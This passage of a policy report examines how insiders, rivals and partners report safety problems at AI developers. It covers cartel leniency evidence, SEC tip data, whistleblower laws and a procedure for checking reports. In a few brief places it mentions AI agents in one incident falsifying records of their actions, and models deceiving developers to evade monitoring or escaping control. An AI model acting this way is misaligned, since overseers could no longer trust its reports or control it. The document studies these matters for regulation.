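Later evidence is mixed. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied 524 US cartels that the government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. It found that stronger leniency had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming. Borrell and colleagues compared the European Union with Spain, which introduced leniency 12 years later. In the short run, the cartels that officials caught had lasted about twice as long as those caught before leniency, but in the long run only about half as long. Durations rise at first because weak cartels collapse when confession becomes attractive, leaving only the durable ones for officials to find. Over time, fewer cartels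 form or last. Leniency probably helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

There is also less of a race to apply for leniency than officials claim. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that companies filed 54% of 338 applications to the European Commission after it had already opened an investigation. He cites an estimate of 80% to 90% for the United States. Many companies were limiting the damage from an investigation more than volunteering a secret. Successive applications in the same cartel came 32 weeks apart on average.

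Guaranteed immunity and raids on related cartels both seem to have led companies to confess earlier. In 2002 the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first company to provide evidence before an investigation began. Before that change, the Commission had received an early application in 24% of the cartels it detected, and the share then nearly tripled. Of 176 applications from cartels with overlapping members, 78 came within six months of a raid on a related cartel.

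Companies can also exploit leniency programmes. The chemicals company Akzo Nobel took part in nine cartels that the EU punished, often with the same partners, according to FREE Policy Briefs, a series of short economics papers. It had its fines reduced seven times for cooperating, including three times to zero. The confessions may have been useful to officials, but a company that confesses first also leaves its competitors to pay, and one that expects leniency has less reason to avoid the next cartel. Borrell and colleagues report that economists also worry that officials will spend their time processing confessions and carry out fewer investigations of their own.

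These samples cover only cartels that officials punished, so they don't measure how often companies make baseless complaints about honest competitors. A regulator should not take the success of leniency as evidence that rivals' accusations are generally reliable, because a cartel member that confesses has to admit its own offence and hand over evidence, while a company can complain about a competitor without doing either.

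### How many tips are useful

The SEC's whistleblower programme gives some idea of how many tips an office has to read to find a good one. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, or roughly one person for every 530 tips.

The other 529 were not necessarily false. A case can take years, so most of the 47 people had probably sent their tips much earlier. An accurate tip may also concern something minor, or something that officials already know. The total also doesn't show how many people wrote in, because one person can send many tips. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, but it is a decent indication that the workload is heavy. Critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort these tips, which would mean each person handles 500 to 830 a year, or two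 or three every working day.

The programme still appears to be worth the effort, as it led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. False tips do little harm if staff can recognise them, but if officials act on too many, companies have less reason to follow the rules because they expect punishment either way. An AI office would get fewer tips than the SEC, but each could take longer to check. An accountant can check a claim about revenue against the company's books, while testing a claim that a model hides dangerous abilities may take weeks.

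### What moved 30 whistleblowers

In the same study, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker also examined 30 individual whistleblowers, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, relying on interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the evidence was unclear they gave a range, so "43–83%" means that 43% of cases definitely fit and another 40% might.

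At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, usually mixed with others. At least a third had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Only four of them used a formal process that could have paid them, so money might have mattered more if it had been on offer. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was the only one who might have acted for money alone. People have good reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to reduce this bias, but some of it probably remains.

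Fear of retaliation discouraged 43–83% of the whistleblowers, and doubt that anybody would act on a report discouraged 40–83%. An office may therefore attract more reports by visibly dealing with the ones it gets. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it, as Shane Jones did at Microsoft.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Where its length was known, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. So part of the delay in disclosure probably came before the whistleblower noticed anything, or after the first report, when nobody acted on it. Better protection for whistleblowers would do little to shorten either delay.

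The sample is seriously limited because it includes only people whose reports had some effect, favours famous cases, and is nearly three-quarters American. Ten or more of these people had a grudge and were still right, so sources with grudges can be worth hearing. But the lists leave out people with grudges who were wrong, so the sample can't show how often a grudge leads to a false accusation.

### The cases nobody hears about

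Like the AI cases, all these samples include only problems that became public. Dyck and colleagues could not study frauds that nobody caught, or those that a company stopped before the public heard of them. Known cases can show who exposed them, but not what share of all problems they represent.

Suppose employees exposed ten safety failures at AI developers and cloud partners exposed one. If employees knew of 20 failures and partners knew of two, both groups reported half of what they knew. If partners knew of 50, they reported only 2% and were almost useless as a source. The public record would be the same in both cases. It can also understate partners' value, because a partner that privately persuades a developer to fix a flaw early may do a lot of good without appearing in the data.

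A regulator could learn more by starting from incidents it found through its own inspections, instead of from disclosures, and asking which insiders had known and whether any had spoken up. OpenAI's agent incidents allow a rough version of this, because the company's later investigations showed what staff had noticed beforehand.

### What carries over to AI developers

The main finding about employees probably applies to AI developers too, since much of what the public has learned about these companies' internal decisions came from employees. The weak record of banks, shareholders and competitors also matches the AI cases fairly well. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 is the clearest exception.

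Short sellers have so far had little chance to provide safety information about AI developers, but that may change. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so investors can now profit from bad news about it. They would look hardest for problems that could lower the share price, such as a lawsuit or a government ban, and they would have a motive to exaggerate them. A dangerous ability that worries experts but not customers might not interest them.

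Rewards are harder to copy in AI because they are usually paid out of a fine. Many of the events that worried AI staff broke no law, so there was no fine to share. Without a penalty, companies also have no reason to race to confess. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, had no penalty to escape by being the first to report the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India. If the law had required the review and set a heavy fine for skipping it, each company would have had to worry that the other might report the test.

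Leniency would suit that kind of case much better than it would suit a dispute between competitors. OpenAI cannot confess to something that happened inside Anthropic, and usually has no evidence of it. Leniency might also help reveal flaws that every developer shares, which competitors otherwise have good reason not to report, but only if hiding such a flaw is an offence.

Large frauds and cartels also differ from safety problems at AI developers in how many people know about them. Large frauds often need help from several departments, and each company in a cartel has its own records. Only about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages. An employer can question a dozen people in an afternoon, so a promise of anonymity protects each of them less than it would protect one of thousands of staff at a bank.

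Timing may be the biggest difference between these cases and AI safety. The US cartels that Levenstein and Suslow could date lasted about six years on average, and customers could still sue for their money afterwards. Courts can't undo a death or recall a model that criminals have copied, and evidence good enough for a fine or a whistleblower award may arrive only after the harm. An AI regulator would therefore have to act on weaker evidence than a fraud or cartel investigator normally needs, and would be wrong more often. It could limit the damage from its mistakes by responding in stages, for example by demanding documents or a new test before ordering a company to withdraw a model.

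## Laws and methods for protecting and checking insiders' reports

A regulator that has to act on weak evidence needs people who are willing to report it. This section compares four sets of rules on whistleblowing at AI developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, a European Union directive and a bill in the US Congress. None of them treats a company as a whistleblower, so none would cover a cloud provider that reported a developer it worked with.

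### California

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Together with California's general labour law, it protects any employee of an AI developer who reports a breach of the law to the government. Only a "covered employee" is also protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

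The danger must come from a *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

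A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to stop her. If she sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This rule could decide cases like the October 2026 firings at OpenAI, where the public evidence is mostly the timing of the firings and each side's account.

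Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They have to send an employee who reports a concern monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, warns that a company could probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

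Critics say that SB 53 covers too few people. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments removed contractors from its protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late changes that narrowed eligibility. LawAI points out that developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people most likely to find a problem have no protection. It also objects that a danger to 49 people would not count, and that companies with revenue of over $500 million face a fine of at most $10,000 for retaliation.

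The main argument for a narrow group is that people who manage these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports to officials should be better informed. LawAI also makes this argument, and thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. Every employee can also report legal breaches, and SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer promises a test in its framework and then skips it, any employee can report that.

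This defence is fairly strong for skipped procedures but weaker for dangers that no framework mentions. The OpenAI employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages could not have relied on the catastrophic-risk rule, because the danger came from a person and was far below its threshold. The defence also does not help contractors.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, included a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, drops that section. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

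The loss is smaller than it looks because New York already has a general whistleblower law, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Employees usually have to tell a supervisor before going to officials, but can skip this if, for example, the danger is imminent or they reasonably expect the company to destroy evidence. But the law mainly helps people who work in New York, and OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco.

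The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects the widest range of people. It covers former workers, contractors, shareholders and suppliers' workers, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer for someone else's report. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide from the evaluator METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026), from August 2026 the directive applies to reports about the EU's AI Act by employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Few of the people who train the leading American models have such contracts. The directive also protects only reports of legal breaches.

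OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed an EU code of practice that partly fills this gap. The companies promise not to retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about serious risks they learned of through work for the company. The promise would cover contractors, but it is unclear how much an engineer in California could do if a company broke it.

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". Sayidali and colleagues write that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that the amendment added contractors, but the original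 bill already included them.

By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither vote made the whistleblower amendment law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

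The table compares the four regimes. The New York column describes the state's general law, since the RAISE Act itself has no whistleblower rules.

| | California | New York | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Proposed |
| Current staff | All for legal breaches; risk staff for catastrophic dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
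| Former staff | SB 53 does not mention them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors | No | Individuals only | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers' staff | Only for legal breaches | Only about their own employer | Yes | Probably, against their own employer |
| Investors | No | No | Shareholders | No |
| Partner companies | No | No | Not as whistleblowers | No |
| What they may report | Legal breaches; catastrophic dangers | Legal breaches; dangers to health or safety | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of federal law; dangers; security lapses |
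| To whom | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, colleague who can investigate | Supervisor, then almost any public body | Internal channel or authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Set by each country | Job back, double lost pay, damages |

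Illinois adopted a similar act in July 2026 that includes whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and RAISE acts both rule out private lawsuits, whereas covered employees in California can sue.

Congress might also override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set federal safety rules for advanced AI and block some state ones. It went to House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). An earlier draft protected employees who reported violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill as introduced gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

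A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) argues that Congress should not trade state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection, because employees would then have fewer violations to report. This argument is strongest against a law that protects only reports of legal violations. Grassley's bill would still protect reports of dangers without the state laws.

### How the rules apply to three insiders

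A safety researcher might give an outside evaluator more information than her employer wanted, as OpenAI seems to have accused Tomek Korbak of doing. None of the three American regimes lists private evaluators among the people she may report to. If she sent the same document to CAISI, the federal government's own AI testers, she would probably be protected in California, provided she had good reason to think it showed a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The law therefore favours a recipient that may know less about the incident than the evaluator does. LawAI adds that evaluators have no protection from retaliation. Lawmakers could fix both problems by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients and protecting the evaluators' staff from retaliation.

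SB 53's rule on catastrophic dangers would not protect an engineer at a partner company, such as Shane Jones at Microsoft, because it covers only a developer's own staff. The harmful images he reported would not have met its threshold either. But California's general law, as Kodama and Chen quote it, protects an employee who reports "a violation of state or federal statute", with no requirement that the employer committed it. A cloud engineer in California who learned that a developer had broken its safety framework could therefore tell the state, and her employer could not lawfully fire her for it, though the developer could still end its contract with her employer.

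Grassley's bill would have protected Jones's letters to senators and the Federal Trade Commission if he reasonably believed that Microsoft was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger. The bill does not cover statements to the public, so it would not have protected his open letter on LinkedIn.

A former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic might want to report something he saw in his old job. His new employer is unlikely to punish him, but OpenAI might threaten a lawsuit or make it hard for him to sell his shares. SB 53 may not help, since it does not mention former staff. Grassley's bill would forbid employers from discriminating against former staff over such reports, and no contract could waive that right. The bill covers reports to officials and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not to the press. It may also not cover reports of flaws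 he finds by testing OpenAI's public models at Anthropic, since OpenAI is not his employer for that work.

He would also gain commercially if the report hurt OpenAI. This doesn't affect his protection, which under the American laws depends on what a whistleblower reasonably believed, not on why he spoke. That seems right, but it means that whoever receives the report has to check it.

### Checking a report from an interested source

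Suppose a developer's rival tells a state office that the developer's newest model gives useful help with making a toxin. The office could check this in five steps:

1. Write down the exact claim and how the source knows it. "Our staff got these answers on Tuesday" is worth much more than "people there say the tests were rushed". Sutskever's memo about Altman would have looked much weaker if the directors had asked where each part came from.
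2. Ask for a document or a test that someone else can repeat. Models don't always give the same answer, so one attempt is not enough. If the model gives the dangerous answer one time in 20, a single attempt will miss it 95% of the time, while 60 attempts will find it at least once about 95% of the time. The office should also run the test on other public models, which was the decisive check in the Fable 5 dispute.
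3. Record the source's stake, including shares, contracts, competing products, recent job changes and any earlier dispute. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a federal office that asks for these details in writing also makes it riskier to invent them.
4. Find someone with the opposite interest. For a rival's accusation, that might be a cloud provider that owns part of the developer. The office should ask whether the two have discussed the matter, because a partner who is repeating the rival's story adds nothing.
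5. Hear the developer, after telling it to preserve its records. The questions should be narrow enough that a vague denial will not answer them. If only a few people knew about the problem, the office can ask for a wider set of documents than it needs, so that the request does not reveal who spoke.

How much a regulator should check a report before acting depends on how bad the danger is. Suppose that withdrawing the model for a week would cost $50 million, and that leaving a flawed model on sale for that week would cause $100 million of harm on average. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 50%. In the earlier numerical example, the chance of a flaw was 25% after a rival's report, and the regulator's own test raised it to 86% if it also found the flaw or lowered it to about 3% if it did not. The regulator should therefore test the model before deciding whether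 to withdraw it.

If the expected harm is $1 billion, withdrawal is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. The office should then have the model withdrawn at once and allow it back if the test finds nothing. Real costs are much harder to estimate, but officials who made even a rough estimate would have to explain why they can't wait two days for a test. The office could also choose a cheaper response than withdrawal, such as blocking one kind of request or asking the developer to monitor it closely.

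Checking reports takes people whom most offices do not have. Suppose an office receives 500 reports a year and spends half a day on each, or 250 working days in total. If one in ten then needs two people for two weeks, that adds 1,000 days. At 220 working days a year, the office needs about six full-time staff, plus lawyers. Some of them must be able to write and run model tests, and at least one should understand biology or hacking well enough to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. This estimate may be too low, since METR's inquiry into a single incident took three researchers and six days on OpenAI's premises, even with the company's cooperation.

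LawAI says that the two California offices that receive these reports, the attorney general's office and the Office of Emergency Services, need access to specialised expertise. It also doubts that either has clear powers to act on a danger that breaks no law. New York may find it easier to pay for experts because, according to Cooley, large developers will have to pay a fee towards its new AI office.

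### Duties that do not depend on motive

A developer that is legally required to report an incident must do so whether or not anyone inside wants to speak. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. That starting point makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by keeping an investigation open. Kodama and Chen report that the EU code gives developers two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

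If New York's rule had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, and the reporting period had started on July 20, when OpenAI's investigators matched the stolen credentials, OpenAI would have had to report by July 23. California's deadline would have been August 4. The public knew about the break-in by July 21, before either deadline.

But the state laws may not have required a report at all, in which case a short deadline would not have helped. Most of the incidents they list involve actual death, injury or other harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows an increased catastrophic risk. Some of the Hugging Face agents falsified records of what they had done, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that incident counted. The Medicare incident probably would not have counted,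 because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI.

Insiders can add a lot to what developers report about incidents. In California, an employee in any job who knows that her company missed a deadline can report it with full protection. She can also say when staff first noticed the problem, which a company has good reason to describe vaguely. And she may know about near misses that no law requires the company to report. But if a developer files a complete report on time, officials gain little from a cloud partner's report of the same incident a week later.

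A partner company can report an incident as a member of the public. Illinois Senate Democrats say their state's law will create a reporting channel for developers and the public, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes similar public reporting in the other state laws. The moderators of the German wiki could also have used such a channel if they had known that an AI developer was involved.

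Rules can also require outside evaluation, so that it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. The EU code generally requires independent evaluators for each new frontier model and recommends giving them at least 20 working days. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. New York dropped its audit requirement from the final RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would set up a national system of private auditors. ARI expects this to take years, but the bill would override state laws immediately.

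Regular testing could replace much of the information that rivals now provide about public models, with less exaggeration. It is a poorer substitute for information from staff, because auditors need employees to tell them which records exist. The lack of protection for people who talk to evaluators is therefore a serious problem.

The US Securities Act of 1933 also lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 therefore gave its banks a strong reason to check whether the company's claims about safety testing were true.

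This duty covers only what was true when the shares went on sale, so it does little about a test that the company skips a year later. A company can also avoid trouble by saying less. An insider is useful because she may know that a particular statement was false at the time of the sale. She can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which might pay her for the information.

### Leaks of secrets and dangerous details

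The American laws protect reports to officials or inside the company, not posts on the internet. This mostly avoids the usual objection to stronger protection, that employees will feel free to give away trade secrets or details that help criminals misuse a model. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for not explicitly protecting public disclosure in an emergency. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has similarly given immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Giving employees a safe way to report to officials may also reduce leaks to the press.

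The objection is stronger when a law protects reports to many officials. New York's general law covers reports to any elected local body and any of its employees, so in principle a researcher could tell a town council clerk how to get weapons advice out of a model. Grassley's bill would let people report to any member of Congress. Few of these offices have secure systems or anyone who could assess the report. Officials can also leak reports, and a regulator that collects working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for hackers.

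Handling reports more carefully could reduce these risks without weakening anyone's protection. An employee can first tell an official what kind of danger there is and which records show it, and save the technical details for a specialist with a secure system. Lawmakers could require this for details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, while letting people take everything else to any official. The New York office will have to limit access to the risk summaries that developers send it. Similar rules for whistleblowers' reports would protect companies' secrets. They would also help whistleblowers, because LawAI found no requirement that California officials keep whistleblowers' names confidential.
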